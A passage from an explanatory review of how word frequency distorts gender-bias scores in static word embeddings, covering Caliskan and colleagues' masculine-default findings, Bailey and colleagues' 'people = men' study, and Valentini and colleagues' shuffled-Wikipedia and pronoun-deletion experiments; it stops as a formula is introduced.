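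More direct evidence comes from the meanings of the words. Caliskan and colleagues took the 1,000 most frequent GloVe words with a statistically significant effect of at least 0.5 in each direction. A clustering program then sorted each thousand into eleven groups of words with similar vectors, and the researchers labelled the groups. The female-leaning groups included:

- beauty ("makeup", "perfume")
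- cooking ("cinnamon", "recipes")
- fashion, health and relationships
- women's names
- two groups of obscene and sexual words.

The male-leaning groups included engineering ("circuit", "physics"), technology companies, sport, religion and war. "CEO" and "Chairman" were in the group of men's names. In a separate analysis of 965 words related to big technology companies, half leaned male in GloVe with at least a small effect size, and 24% leaned female with at least a small effect size.

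Word frequency can hardly explain why "cinnamon" leans female and "circuit" leans male, so the groups are good evidence that the vectors reflect gender stereotypes. They are not evidence that more words lean male, because the procedure takes a thousand words from each side regardless of how many words lean each way.

The words on the male list are also more common than those on the female list. Among the 1,000 most common GloVe words, 178 have a male effect above 0.5 and only 37 have a female effect that large, so the male list fills up sooner. The female list had 113 adjectives and the male list 66, which Caliskan and colleagues interpret as a sign that women, as the non-default gender, receive more description. Part of that difference could come from word frequency, because common and rare words differ in their mix of word classes.

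Caliskan and colleagues also compared the scores with human ratings of nearly 20,000 words. In GloVe, female-leaning words were slightly more pleasant (a rank correlation of 0.07) and conveyed less dominance (−0.20). The pleasantness result is hard to attribute to frequency. Frequent words tend to be more pleasant (a correlation of 0.23), so an artificial male shift among them would tend to make male-leaning words look more pleasant, the opposite of what they found.

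Their comparison over time is weaker. They cite FastText's lower bias to suggest that women's representation improved between the 2014 and 2017 data. But the two sets of embeddings were also trained differently, and among the 100,000 most frequent words, FastText has the larger majority of male-leaning words.

### Words for people

Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, tested a more specific form of the male default by asking whether words for people in general, such as "person" and "humanity", are closer to words for men than to words for women. Philosophers and sociologists have long argued that people treat men as typical human beings and women as a special case.

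The researchers used FastText vectors from the May 2017 Common Crawl and longer lists of gender terms, with 38 female and 36 male words. Six coders who did not know the hypothesis rated how well most of the words fitted the concepts. The researchers then calculated the average cosine between each of 30 words for people and the female terms, and did the same with the male terms. The averages were 0.14 for the female terms and 0.16 for the male terms, a difference of 0.017 before rounding.

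They made the same comparison with words for personality traits and with verbs that describe what people do, and repeated everything with GloVe vectors after registering their methods in advance. The effect size here is the difference between the male and female averages divided by the standard deviation of the cosines, and positive values mean closer to the male terms:

| Target words | Number | Difference in cosine, FastText | Effect size, FastText | Effect size, GloVe |
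|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Words for people | 30 | 0.017 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Traits from personality research | 538 | 0.013 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Traits from research on stereotypes | 178 | 0.009 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Verbs | 252 | 0.011 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

The result for words that refer to people does not depend on the generic use of "he" and "man". Without these words and their female counterparts, the FastText effect was still 0.43. Bailey and colleagues found the same pattern in vectors from biomedical research and clinical notes.

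The comparison lacks a baseline. In Caliskan and colleagues' FastText results, 57% of the 100,000 most common words lean male, and most of those words have nothing to do with people. A list of words for furniture or weather might also lean male. To show that "person" is a special case, researchers would need to compare it with unrelated words of similar frequency.

A second finding is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares traits with each other, so an error that shifted all traits equally could not produce it. In the first list of traits, words for women were closer to traits that raters considered typical of women than to traits typical of men, with an effect size of 0.34. Words for men showed a difference of only 0.06. Bailey and colleagues had predicted this asymmetry, reasoning that if men stand for people in general, writers will connect them with any human trait.

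### The checks on frequency

Bailey and colleagues tested whether the male terms were simply more common than the female ones, and they report the test in the paper's *Supplementary online materials*. They ranked the gender terms by position in the FastText vocabulary and compared the two groups with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group tends to rank above the other. The average rank was 35.4 for the male terms and 39.5 for the female terms, where 1 is the most frequent, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.416). They concluded that frequency could not explain their result.

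The test is too weak for that conclusion. Its figures imply that a randomly chosen male term would be more common than a randomly chosen female term about 56% of the time, with a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points. A ranking also doesn't show how large the gaps are. "He" could be three times as common as "she" and rank only a few places higher. The test also covers only the gender terms, even though some words for people, such as "they" and "them", are among the most common in English.

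Bailey and colleagues also argued that even if the male terms were more common, this would only make the vectors for the female terms less precise, and that such noise could explain the result only if it had a direction. But the error in the proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues does have a direction, and it can shift many neutral words the same way.

The supplement also reports permutation tests, which randomly reassigned the gender terms to the female and male lists 10,000 times. "He" sometimes counted as female, for example. The difference was recalculated each time, and random lists almost never produced one as large as the real one (p < 0.001). The result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of which terms were on which list. But mixing the lists also evens out any difference in frequency between them, so the tests cannot distinguish an effect of gender from an effect of frequency.

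### Two explanations for the same counts

Later studies support parts of the default interpretation but leave the role of frequency open. In *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024) sorted 100 personality traits by gender and race. Using the same 840-billion-token GloVe vectors, they found that 65% of the traits leaned male and interpreted this as evidence that English centres on men. With vectors from smaller corpora, the share was 56% for GloVe and 55% for FastText. The share fell to 33–37% with contextual vectors, which depend on the sentence around a word. The cause of this reversal is unclear because the models differ in both training text and method, but it shows that a count of male-leaning words can depend heavily on how researchers compute the vectors.

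In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) measured the gender associations of about 40,000 English words in twelve models, including word2vec, GloVe and FastText, and found that abstract words lean more male than concrete ones. The average correlation between male association and concreteness was weak, at −0.085, but controlling for word frequency left it practically unchanged. It also held within each fifth of the vocabulary by frequency. This comparison depends less on frequency than a count of how many words fall on the male side of zero, because a shift common to all words of similar frequency would largely cancel out when words are compared with each other, but does not cancel out in a count.

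Gender scores therefore contain real information about meaning, but two explanations for why common words lean male remain, and both could be true. One is that common words appear more often near male terms or in similar contexts. The other is that the score itself shifts with frequency. Male terms are often more common than female ones, so if training leaves traces of frequency in the vectors, common target words may end up closer to male terms for that reason alone.

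The explanations make different predictions for a text whose words have been put in random order. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency the same but removes any particular connection between "nurse" and "she", or "engineer" and "he". If common words lean male only because of the words they appear near, their average score should fall to about zero, like that of rare words. If frequency itself shifts the score, common words should still lean male, and more strongly the more common they are. An equal lean at every frequency would suggest a constant error from the gender terms. Valentini and colleagues ran this test on Wikipedia.

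## Gender scores in a shuffled Wikipedia

Valentini and colleagues compared gender scores with word frequency in vectors that others had trained. They then did the same with vectors they trained themselves, first on the English Wikipedia and then on copies of it with the words in random order. Common words leaned male every time, even in the shuffled copies, where no word has any real connection with men or women. The study tested GloVe and SGNS but not FastText.

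### Scores in ordinary text

The pretrained GloVe vectors came from 2014 Wikipedia and a newswire archive, and the SGNS vectors came from Google News. Neither set comes with word counts, so Valentini and colleagues grouped the words by frequency rank into bins on a logarithmic scale. Each bin's effect size is its average gender score in standard deviations.

In GloVe, the average score moved steadily from female to male as words became more common. The 3,000 or so most common words leaned male with large effect sizes, while rarer words leaned female with medium to large ones. In the Google News vectors, rarer words leaned slightly female and the 100 most common words leaned strongly male. Valentini and colleagues were startled that the scores were so closely linked to frequency, because a word's gender score should depend on its meaning and its neighbours. They also warned against comparing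 the two sets of vectors, since the corpus, the vocabulary and the training all differ.

Valentini and colleagues removed most of those differences by training both methods on the April 2021 Wikipedia, with the same vocabulary of 222,144 words and the same window of ten words on each side. They ran GloVe for 100 passes over its co-occurrence counts and left SGNS at Gensim's default settings. The general pattern held, with GloVe scores becoming more male as frequency rose and common words in SGNS leaning male with medium to large effect sizes.

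This result still fits a real masculine default, because in ordinary text a word's frequency and its contexts come as a package.

### Why shuffling isolates frequency

Valentini and colleagues then made five copies of the corpus and randomly shuffled the words in each, which kept every word's count but removed its original contexts.

A word that occurs 10,000 times has 200,000 neighbours, counting ten words on each side and ignoring the ends of sentences. In a shuffled copy, on average about 1,400 of them are "he" and about 410 are "she". These averages are the same for "nurse" and "engineer" if both occur 10,000 times. SGNS and GloVe ignore spelling, so any difference between the gender scores of two words with equal counts in the shuffled copy is due to chance. A score that measured only context would average zero there in every frequency bin.

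FastText would complicate this design because "she" and "the" would still share a character sequence in shuffled text. A gender score from FastText vectors trained on that text could therefore reflect spelling as well as frequency.

Chance affects rare words more than common ones. In the shuffled text, a word that occurs 100 times has at most 2,000 neighbours, of which about 14 would be "he" and 4 would be "she". It would have less than a 1% chance of occurring near "hers" even once. Oyama and colleagues used shuffling to measure this kind of error in a different quantity, how far the mix of words around a given word differs from the mix in the whole corpus. In an infinitely long shuffled text, this difference would be zero for every word. When they shuffled their corpus of 17 million words, it was large for rare words through chance alone. They averaged this error over ten shuffles and subtracted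 it from the value in the real text.

Valentini and colleagues likewise averaged each word's gender score over their five copies, which reduces chance variation but preserves any shift that recurs in every copy. Training GloVe on the five copies took about 250 hours on their desktop computer, at about half an hour per pass. Oyama and colleagues decided that retraining their own vectors on shuffled text would take too much computing, so they estimated the error in vector length by a quicker method.

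### The male lean without context

The average score did not fall to zero. In both methods, scores shifted toward male as word frequency rose, with large effect sizes for words that occurred about 10,000 times or more. Rare words leaned female on average in GloVe and slightly male in SGNS, with small effect sizes.

Only about 5% of the vocabulary (11,840 words) occurs more than 10,000 times, but a study of the 10,000 most common words in this corpus would examine only words from this group. The female lean of rare words in GloVe affects far more of the vocabulary. Averaging GloVe scores over all words, with equal weight, could therefore give a result closer to female than averaging over common words alone, even though both averages come from the same meaningless text.

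Averaging over five shuffled copies inflates the effect sizes. Most of the spread among words of similar frequency in shuffled text is chance, and averaging five independent values can shrink chance variation by a factor of up to $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2. The effect size has that spread in its denominator, so it can be up to 2.2 times as large as in a single copy. A value of −0.8 might correspond to only −0.36 for one copy. The larger effect sizes are therefore not evidence that shuffled text produces a stronger male lean than real text. However, averaging cannot create the lean or make it grow with frequency.

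### The frequency gap between the gender terms

Valentini and colleagues propose that the score reflects the difference in frequency between the male and female terms, which shuffling doesn't change. They cite earlier evidence that word vectors contain information about frequency. This information would bring common target words closer to the more common male terms and, in GloVe, might bring rare words closer to the less common female terms.

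The five shuffles cannot test this explanation because the gender terms have the same frequencies in all of them. Testing it requires changing those frequencies, as Valentini and colleagues did in their follow-up study by making "he" rarer.

The explanation also leaves open which gender terms matter. The rare term "hers" contributes one eighth of every female average. In an invented example, a common target word has a cosine of 0.10 with "hers" and 0.30 with each of the other fifteen terms. Its female average is 0.275 and its male average is 0.30, so it scores −0.025, although it is equally close to "she" and "he". A single rare term could produce a male lean across all common words in this way. Valentini and colleagues did not report scores without "hers". If the lean shrank a great deal without it, frequency would still be the cause, but a better word list would remove much of the problem.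 The large gap between the pronouns would be a more likely source if the lean hardly changed.

### Comparison with the 2019 proof

The proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues also implies that neutral words will get non-zero scores if the gender terms differ in frequency. Shuffled text is a good way to test this because every target word in it is neutral by design. The experiment does find non-zero scores, but their direction is harder to reconcile with the proof.

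In the proof, the direction of the error depends on how vector length changes with frequency and on the sign of $m$, the inner product that the neutral word has with both gender terms. If the male term is the more common one, the neutral word scores as follows:

| Inner product $m$ | More common terms have longer vectors | More common terms have shorter vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Male | Female |
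| Positive | Female | Male |

Under the proof's assumptions, $m$ is negative for every target in shuffled text if training uses more than one noise word, because every pair of words has a PMI of zero on average. The male lean would then require common terms to have longer vectors, a relationship that Arora and colleagues derived and Ethayarajh and colleagues rely on. But the error also shrinks as the target's own vector gets longer. If common words have longer vectors, they should have the weakest male lean, but Valentini and colleagues found that they have the strongest.

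If $m$ were positive and common words had shorter vectors, both the direction and the trend would be right. Mimno and Thompson found that word vectors lie in a narrow cone, which makes a positive $m$ plausible. Shorter vectors for common words would fit the link that Oyama and colleagues found between vector length and distinctive contexts, since only rare words have distinctive contexts in shuffled text, and only by chance. But Wilson and Schakel found longer vectors for frequent artificial words, which conflicts with this explanation. A positive $m$ would contradict the proof's assumption about how word vectors relate to context vectors, so the match would not confirm the proof.

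In GloVe, rare words lean female and common words lean male, so $m$ would also have to change sign somewhere between them, and the proof gives no reason to expect that.

Neither Valentini study cites the proof, and no published work seems to reconcile its formula with the measured scores. The formula may describe one part of the error, and the similarity among common words may be another. Measuring the vector lengths and inner products of the gender terms in the shuffled corpora would do much to settle this.

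### What remains of the masculine default

Caliskan and colleagues found that 77% of the 1,000 most common GloVe words lean male, and called this "direct evidence of a masculine default". That description is too strong, because common words also lean male in the shuffled Wikipedia, where words no longer have meaningful contexts. The lean grows with frequency there too, as it did in their GloVe counts. A male majority among common words is therefore not enough to show that writers use those words in male contexts.

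Caliskan and colleagues cited research showing that word frequency affects the gender direction in word vectors and makes bias harder to remove. In their limitations section, they discussed words with several senses but not whether frequency might produce the male majority. They had no shuffled control and could not have made one, because they did not have the original corpora. Valentini and colleagues were testing the measure in general and did not discuss the 77% figure.

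The error could be large enough to account for a majority of that size. If the scores in a frequency bin follow a bell curve, an average 0.8 standard deviations below zero puts 79% of the words on the male side. Correcting for the averaging over five copies might lower that share to as little as 64%. Both shares would be the same with the SC-WEAT.

It would be a mistake to subtract either share from 77% and call the remainder real, for several reasons:

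- In real text, differences in meaning spread the scores more widely, so a shift of the same size pushes fewer words across zero.
- The GloVe vectors come from a web corpus about 500 times as large as Wikipedia. An occurrence count of 10,000 is roughly 6 per million words in Wikipedia, and a word with the same share of the web corpus would occur about 5 million times. Nobody has established whether the error depends on the count or on the share.
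- The gap between "he" and "she" may be wider or narrower on the web than in an encyclopedia.

The published 77% could be mostly artefact, or it could include a substantial real lean. To estimate this well, researchers would need to train two sets of vectors on the same web text, one in its original order and one shuffled, with identical vocabularies and settings, then compare the average scores of words with the same frequency. Valentini and colleagues have such a pair for Wikipedia, but they used it to show that the error exists and did not estimate how much of the lean in ordinary Wikipedia it explains.

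The shuffling experiment provides no FastText gender scores to compare with the FastText counts. In their follow-up study, Valentini and colleagues found that the similarity between FastText vectors depends on word frequency in shuffled text, which gives reason to suspect a similar error in the counts. The direction and size of that error for these gender terms are unknown.

The experiment undermines the argument that a language is male by default because many of its words lean male. It casts much less doubt on the evidence about particular subjects, such as cooking and engineering.

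### Counting "he" and "she" separately

Valentini and colleagues treat the greater frequency of male terms as a separate bias that researchers should measure by counting. They cite earlier research which found that male terms usually outnumber female ones in books and films. A gender score that reflects this imbalance has arguably still detected something real, because men do get more attention in a text where "he" occurs more than three times as often as "she".

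Pronoun counts and gender scores are easier to interpret when kept separate. The count gives one result for the whole of Wikipedia. The same pronoun imbalance affects the gender scores of target words by different amounts, depending on how common the words are, and in GloVe the effect changes direction for rare words. Someone who saw only the score of "engineer" could not tell how much of it came from the pronoun counts and how much from the way the text describes engineers.

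### How far the result extends

Valentini and colleagues tested one language, one corpus and one pair of word lists. They expect the error to appear with other lists, other kinds of bias and other types of text, as long as the terms being compared differ in frequency. This is a reasonable inference for other English texts, because shuffling removes the subject matter, so a shuffled encyclopedia differs from a shuffled newspaper mainly in its word counts. The size of the error could still vary considerably with those counts.

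In their follow-up study, Valentini and colleagues caution that the results may not apply directly to languages with more complex word forms or richer grammatical gender. Finnish, for example, uses one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so a Finnish word list would lack the pair with the largest frequency gap in English.

Another limit is that Valentini and colleagues used the default settings. They did so because social scientists usually do, and because no one has labelled words with their true level of bias, so there was no target for tuning. Their follow-up varied the settings but measured how frequency affects similarity between words in general. It is still unknown whether a different window or number of noise words would reduce the error in gender scores.

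The error in gender scores could be smaller in real text than in shuffled corpora. In a shuffled corpus, frequency is the only systematic difference between words, so little else influences the 300 numbers in each vector. In real text, most of those numbers have to reflect meaning, and frequency may have less influence on the vector's final direction.

How much smaller probably depends on the word. Oyama and colleagues measured how distinctive each word's contexts are in real text and got 0.04 for "the", "in" and "and", compared with more than 10 for some rare specialised words. The mix of words around "the" is almost the same as in the corpus overall, which is what shuffling produces for every common word. The shuffled corpus therefore imitates the real one fairly closely for words like "the", but less closely for "nurse" or "engineer". If so, the most striking result in the GloVe counts,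 that 93 of the 100 most common words lean male, is also the most open to doubt.

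## How word frequency gets into the vectors

If common words lean male in shuffled text, frequency must affect the cosines behind the gender scores. In their follow-up study, Valentini and colleagues measured how the cosine between any two words depends on how often the words occur. Common words were similar to one another with every method, in both real and shuffled text. Other researchers had already found that a word's frequency is related to the direction of its vector, the vector's length, and the region of the space where it lies.

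### Earlier evidence

Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings*, tested whether a simple classifier could tell common words from rare ones by their vectors. They took vectors from six methods, including GloVe and CBOW, and scaled them to the same length so that only direction remained. The cut-off between common and rare ranged from 100 to 50,000 occurrences. The classifier beat guessing with all six methods, and with GloVe it was almost perfect at cut-offs up to 1,000. This surprised them because GloVe has adjustable constants that could absorb frequency. CBOW vectors contained much less frequency information than GloVe vectors from the same text. Schnabel and colleagues concluded that most of these differences come from the methods, not from how common words behave in English.

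Common and rare words differ in meaning as well as frequency, so a classifier cannot show that frequency affects the vectors directly. Wilson and Schakel removed the difference in meaning by replacing each occurrence of a word such as "squad" with one of a series of made-up words, using the first about half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on. These words therefore had roughly the same contexts. Their vectors differed in direction as well as length, and the direction changed smoothly from the most common word to the rarest.

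Wilson and Schakel also inserted a meaningless word into the corpus at random, as one word in every 200, and split it into versions in the same way. Its contexts are random, like those of every word in a shuffled corpus. The vectors for versions with about 19,000 occurrences or fewer were roughly at right angles to one another, as random vectors would be. Wilson and Schakel attributed this to too little training, because a word that can occur anywhere needs many occurrences to sample all its contexts. Above that level the vectors settled on a stable, nonzero position, so even a meaningless word can get a definite direction if it occurs often enough.

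The evidence on vector length is less consistent. Arora and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between squared length and log frequency in their own vectors, but they mention, without giving figures, that it is much weaker for other types of embedding.

GloVe and SGNS arrange common and rare words differently. Mimno and Thompson compared the vectors of 400 words, drawn from four frequency bands, with their average. In GloVe, the most common words formed a cluster that pointed away from the rarer ones. In SGNS, whose vectors lie in a narrow cone, frequency made much less difference. After the vectors were scaled to equal length, the most common and the rarest words were closest to the average, and words of moderate frequency deviated the most.

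In *FRAGE*, Gong, He and colleagues (2018) examined word2vec vectors from Google News and vectors from a translation program. They called the most frequent fifth of each vocabulary popular and the rest rare. When they projected the vectors onto two dimensions, the two groups occupied different regions. More than 90% of the nearest neighbours of rare words were also rare, but neighbours picked at random would be rare 80% of the time, so the separate regions are stronger evidence that frequency affects the vectors. As an example of the harm, they cite "Peking", whose nearest neighbours in word2vec included "quickest" and "multicellular", while "Beijing" was far away.

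*Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) found one axis in SGNS vectors that correlated strongly with word frequency and seemed to have no particular meaning. It used independent component analysis, a method for finding axes that vary as independently of each other as possible. Many of the other axes corresponded to a topic.

### Similarity between random pairs

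These studies did not establish how much frequency changes the cosine between two ordinary words, or whether the pattern would remain without meaningful contexts. Valentini and colleagues again trained vectors on the April 2021 Wikipedia, this time with FastText as well as SGNS and GloVe, and grouped the words into frequency bins. For each combination of bins, they averaged the cosines of 500 random word pairs. The result is a grid of averages, with separate values for, say, common words paired with common words and common words paired with rare ones.

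In all three methods, average similarity was highest for pairs of common words. In GloVe, words of about the same frequency also had moderate to high similarity, even if both were rare. Words of very different frequency had low similarity, so a word with a million occurrences would typically be far from one with a hundred.

These results could reflect real usage, since many of the most common words are grammatical words such as "of" and "which", which may well share contexts. Valentini and colleagues therefore repeated the measurements on a shuffled corpus, where every pair of words should have the same similarity on average. Similarity still varied with frequency. Words with about 10,000 occurrences or more were similar to one another in all three methods. Similarity was lower for other combinations of frequencies, in ways that depended on the method. In SGNS, for instance, rare words had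 low similarity to each other. Four further shuffles gave the same general result.

Valentini and colleagues took 100 words from each frequency bin, scaled their vectors to length one and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors differ most. The average position of each bin on the top two components followed frequency closely in real text, and even more closely in shuffled text. Frequency would probably be less prominent in a random sample of the vocabulary, where most words are rare and frequency varies much less than in a sample with equal numbers of words from each bin. This does not affect the comparison between real and shuffled text, because both used the same kind of sample.

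### Chance differences and a real frequency pattern

When the text is shuffled, every word has the same expected neighbours, so any two words that occur often enough should have nearly the same vector. High similarity among common words is therefore expected. The distortion is that rare words do not get that vector, even though their expected neighbours are also the same. Valentini and colleagues suggest this may be because a rare word has too few neighbours to represent the whole corpus, which makes its vector noisier, but they did not test this separately.

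A simple model shows how much noise alone could explain. Suppose that each vector in shuffled text is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a random part of length $s$, which is larger for rarer words. In 300 dimensions, random parts are almost at right angles to each other and to the shared part. The cosine between words $i$ and $j$ is then about

$$\cos(i,j) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+s_i^2)(1+s_j^2)}}$$

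If $s^2$ is 0.25 for common words and 3 for rare ones, two common words have a cosine of 0.80 and two rare words have a cosine of 0.25. A common word and a rare word have a cosine of 0.45. With this kind of noise, the cosine of a mixed pair always falls between the other two.

The model fits the low similarity among rare words in SGNS. It would also produce a male lean in shuffled text if the female terms had noisier vectors on average, which they might, because "hers" is so rare. Every target word would then be slightly closer to the male terms, and the gap would be largest for common targets, whose own vectors contain little noise. SGNS gender scores in the shuffled Wikipedia followed this pattern, leaning strongly male for common words and slightly male for rare ones.

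Noise alone does not explain the GloVe results. In real text, pairs of one common and one rare word were less similar than pairs of rare words, which noise cannot produce, and in shuffled text rare words leaned female. GloVe vectors must therefore also contain a systematic difference between common and rare words. The component analysis suggests something similar for SGNS. When the vectors in each frequency bin are averaged, their random parts cancel out and leave a shared part that is shorter for rarer words. Noise alone would therefore place the bin averages along one line, and would not easily make a second component follow frequency too.

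One possible cause of the GloVe pattern is that its training ignores pairs of words that never co-occur. Take words with a million occurrences and words with a thousand, and suppose that they co-occur only by chance in a corpus of 1.7 billion words:

| Pair | Expected co-occurrences | Logarithm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Common and common | 12,000 | 9.4 |
| Common and rare | 12 | 2.5 |
| Rare and rare | 0.012 | −4.4 |

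The logarithms fall in equal steps, so GloVe's constants alone could match all three, leaving nothing for the vectors to represent. But about 99% of the rare pairs never co-occur, and training skips them. The rest usually co-occur once, which gives a logarithm of 0 (ignoring GloVe's weighting by distance). That is well above −4.4, so the constants can no longer fit every pair. Training can reduce the error by making the vectors of words with similar frequencies point the same way and those of words with different frequencies point apart. This explanation is a conjecture from the formula, and the experiments do not test it. One way to test it would be to train on the same counts with the missing pairs included.

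### The course of training

Valentini and colleagues also measured the similarity grid for SGNS after each pass through the shuffled corpus. After the first pass, rare words were relatively similar to each other. The differences between frequency bins grew over the later passes, and by the end frequency accounted for the main differences between vectors.

They present their explanation for this sequence as an intuition. They think that by the end of the first pass, the vectors of rare words have "probably moved very little" from their random starting points, while those of common words have already had many varied updates. They suggest that as training continues, the particular co-occurrences matter less and frequency matters more. Gong and colleagues had proposed a similar account. They found that the vectors of popular words moved twice as far on average during training as those of rare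 words, which stayed near the origin, where all vectors start.

Rare words may have been similar after one pass because of the shared push that Mimno and Thompson describe. Early in training, each noise word influences an update about as much as the real neighbour does, so five noise words outweigh one neighbour, and the updates drive word vectors as a group away from the context vectors. Because the starting vectors are very short, even a few such updates could turn the vectors of rare words in the same direction while moving them only a short distance. Staying near the starting point does not explain the similarity, because random starting vectors normally point in all directions and their average cosine is about zero.

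Recording the cosine between each vector and its starting point after every pass would help to decide between these explanations. Researchers have made a comparable measurement in language models, which also store one vector for each word or word fragment at their input. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that the vectors of frequent words settle earlier, and that less frequent words keep stronger connections to their starting vectors even at the end of training. The arrangement of the vectors also increasingly reflected frequency rank during training. This supports the claim that rare words stay closer to their starting points, although these models train on a different task. Frequent words are also more often grammatical words, and the study could not separate the effect of frequency from the effect of being a grammatical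 word.

### Seventy-eight settings

An unusual choice of settings might have caused the effect, so Valentini and colleagues varied them and retrained on the shuffled corpus each time. They tried windows of 2, 5 and 10 words, and final vectors with and without the context vectors added, which gave 6 combinations for GloVe. For SGNS and FastText, they also tried 1, 5 and 15 noise words and noise distribution exponents of 0.75 and 1, which gave 36 combinations for each method and 78 across the three methods.

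They needed a single number for how strongly similarity depends on frequency. If $m_c$ is the average cosine in cell $c$ of the grid, $\bar{m}$ is the overall average and there are $K$ cells, the root mean squared error is

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}(m_c - \bar{m})^2}$$

The error would be zero if every combination of frequencies had the same average similarity. With 500 pairs per cell, some variation is inevitable, so Valentini and colleagues calculated a control value for each setting. They randomly reassigned the measured cosines to the word pairs, which breaks any link with frequency, and recomputed the error. The control values were close to zero, and the actual errors were clearly higher in all 78 settings.

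Two settings could have the same error even if one draws common words together and the other separates common words from rare ones, and these patterns would affect gender scores differently. The experiment also left out some choices that might matter, including the subsampling threshold, the number of dimensions and the number of passes. It shows that the usual adjustments to windows and noise words do not remove the effect, but settings it did not test might.

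Valentini and colleagues then used a regression to look for settings that make the effect stronger or weaker. For cosine similarity, the estimated effects of the settings were all between −0.03 and +0.02, and none was statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with the control. The regression has 156 observations, but there are only 78 settings. If the other 78 observations are the control values, which stay near zero whatever the setting, the estimates would be only about half as large as the true effects, and the test could easily miss a real difference.

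Valentini and colleagues repeated the analysis with Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the ends of two vectors, instead of cosine, and similarity still depended on frequency in every setting. This is unsurprising, because Euclidean distance also depends on the lengths of the vectors, which vary with frequency. The one setting that mattered here was adding the context vectors, which made the dependence significantly stronger, by 0.26 on the error measure.

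### The opposite result in contextual models

*Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that cosine underestimates how similar frequent words are. It studied BERT, a Google language model that computes a new vector each time a word occurs. The first test used 5,423 pairs of sentences that share a word, and experts had labeled whether the word has the same meaning in both. Among pairs with the same meaning, the cosine between the word's two vectors fell by about 0.011 each time the word's frequency doubled. In the tenth of pairs with the most frequent words, the experts judged 54% to have the same meaning, but classifying by cosine gave only 25%.

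The effect also appeared between different words in a second dataset, where people had rated the similarity of two words in context from 1 to 10. Pairs of frequent words had lower cosines than pairs of rarer words with the same rating. Frequent words tend to have more senses, which could scatter their vectors, but frequency still had an effect after Zhou and colleagues controlled for the number of senses.

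Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to how widely a word's vectors spread. For each of 39,621 words, they took ten occurrences and calculated the radius of the smallest sphere containing all ten vectors. The radius rose with log frequency, with a correlation of 0.62. They argue geometrically, in two dimensions, that a larger sphere can leave a smaller share of a word's vectors close enough to another word to count as similar. *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by ℓ2 Norm Discounting* (Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala, 2023) later proposed a correction based on vector length.

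A static embedding has only one vector per word, and more occurrences make that vector less noisy, which can bring common words closer together. In BERT, each occurrence has its own vector, and the vectors of a common word cover a larger region and lie further apart. Frequency can therefore raise the cosine between common words in static embeddings and lower it in BERT, so a correction designed for BERT could make the error in static vectors worse. The two studies also use different standards. Zhou and colleagues compare cosines with human judgements of particular word pairs, while Valentini and colleagues compare average cosines across frequency bins, including in shuffled text, where there is no meaning to judge.

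## What happens to gender scores when "he" is made rarer

Valentini and colleagues suspected that common words lean male in shuffled text because male terms are more frequent than female ones. In the second half of their follow-up study, they changed that gap by deleting Wikipedia sentences containing "he" until the word was rare. They then trained new vectors and scored the same target words again. Scores shifted differently in SGNS, FastText and GloVe. GloVe scores changed the most, with some words switching from male-leaning to female-leaning and others doing the reverse.

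### Deleting sentences at random

The experiment used "she" as the only female term and "he" as the only male term, so that any shift could be attributed to the frequency of a single word. A program randomly deleted sentences containing "he" until the word's count fell to a target. This also removed about 6% of the occurrences of "she", because some of the deleted sentences contained both pronouns.

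| Corpus | "he" | "she" | Ratio of "he" to "she" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original Wikipedia | 11.8 million | 3.5 million | 3.4 to 1 |
| Some sentences deleted | 1 million | 3.4 million | 1 to 3.4 |
| More deleted | 100,000 | 3.3 million | 1 to 33 |
| Nearly all deleted | 10,000 | 3.3 million | 1 to 330 |

The step to a million is the most realistic because it reverses the original ratio. An ordinary corpus is unlikely to contain "she" 330 times as often as "he". Gaps that large do exist within the standard lists of eight terms per gender, though. In Wikipedia, for example, "his" occurs almost 1,700 times as often as "hers".

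The target words came from the Glasgow Norms, 5,553 English words that people rated from feminine to masculine. Valentini and colleagues removed words that had several meanings, contained capital letters or were missing from any of the vocabularies. They also removed words that changed frequency bins when the sentences were deleted, so that each target's own frequency would stay roughly the same. This left 4,384 words.

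### Three different responses

In SGNS, making "he" rarer moved the gender scores of frequent target words towards female and left those of low- and medium-frequency words roughly unchanged. The measured gender gap between a common word and a rare one therefore changes when "he" is made rarer.

FastText scores moved towards female in every frequency bin. When "he" was rare enough, all the words had positive scores, so even a word that people consider masculine would have scored as female. Valentini and colleagues point out that when the average score of all words is high, a researcher could mistake one word's high score for a fact about that word. Comparing each score with the average would reveal the problem. If the shift were the same for every word, it would also cancel out in a WEAT.

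In GloVe, frequent words moved towards whichever pronoun was more common, and rare words moved towards the rarer one. As "he" became rarer relative to "she", frequent words therefore became more female and rare words more male. GloVe scores also followed this pattern in the shuffled Wikipedia, where "he" was more common, so frequent words leaned male and rare words leaned female.

### "War", "hostess" and "lioness"

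To show the effect on single words, Valentini and colleagues picked one male, one female and one neutral word from each of five frequency bins. They classed words by human ratings, which they reversed so that 7 meant most feminine. Words rated 2 or lower counted as male, words rated 6 or higher as female and the rest as neutral. In all three classes, as "he" became rarer, the GloVe gender scores of words with 100,000 or more occurrences shifted toward female, and those of words with fewer than 10,000 shifted toward male.

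When "he" was made rare enough, "war", "battle" and the neutral words "new" and "art" all scored as female, and more strongly so than "hostess". "Lioness" could score as more strongly male than "wrestler", "battle" or "war". Words gendered by definition, such as "daughter" and "grandpa", shifted in the same way as words with stereotyped associations, such as "beauty" and "battle".

A simple formula can reproduce this pattern:

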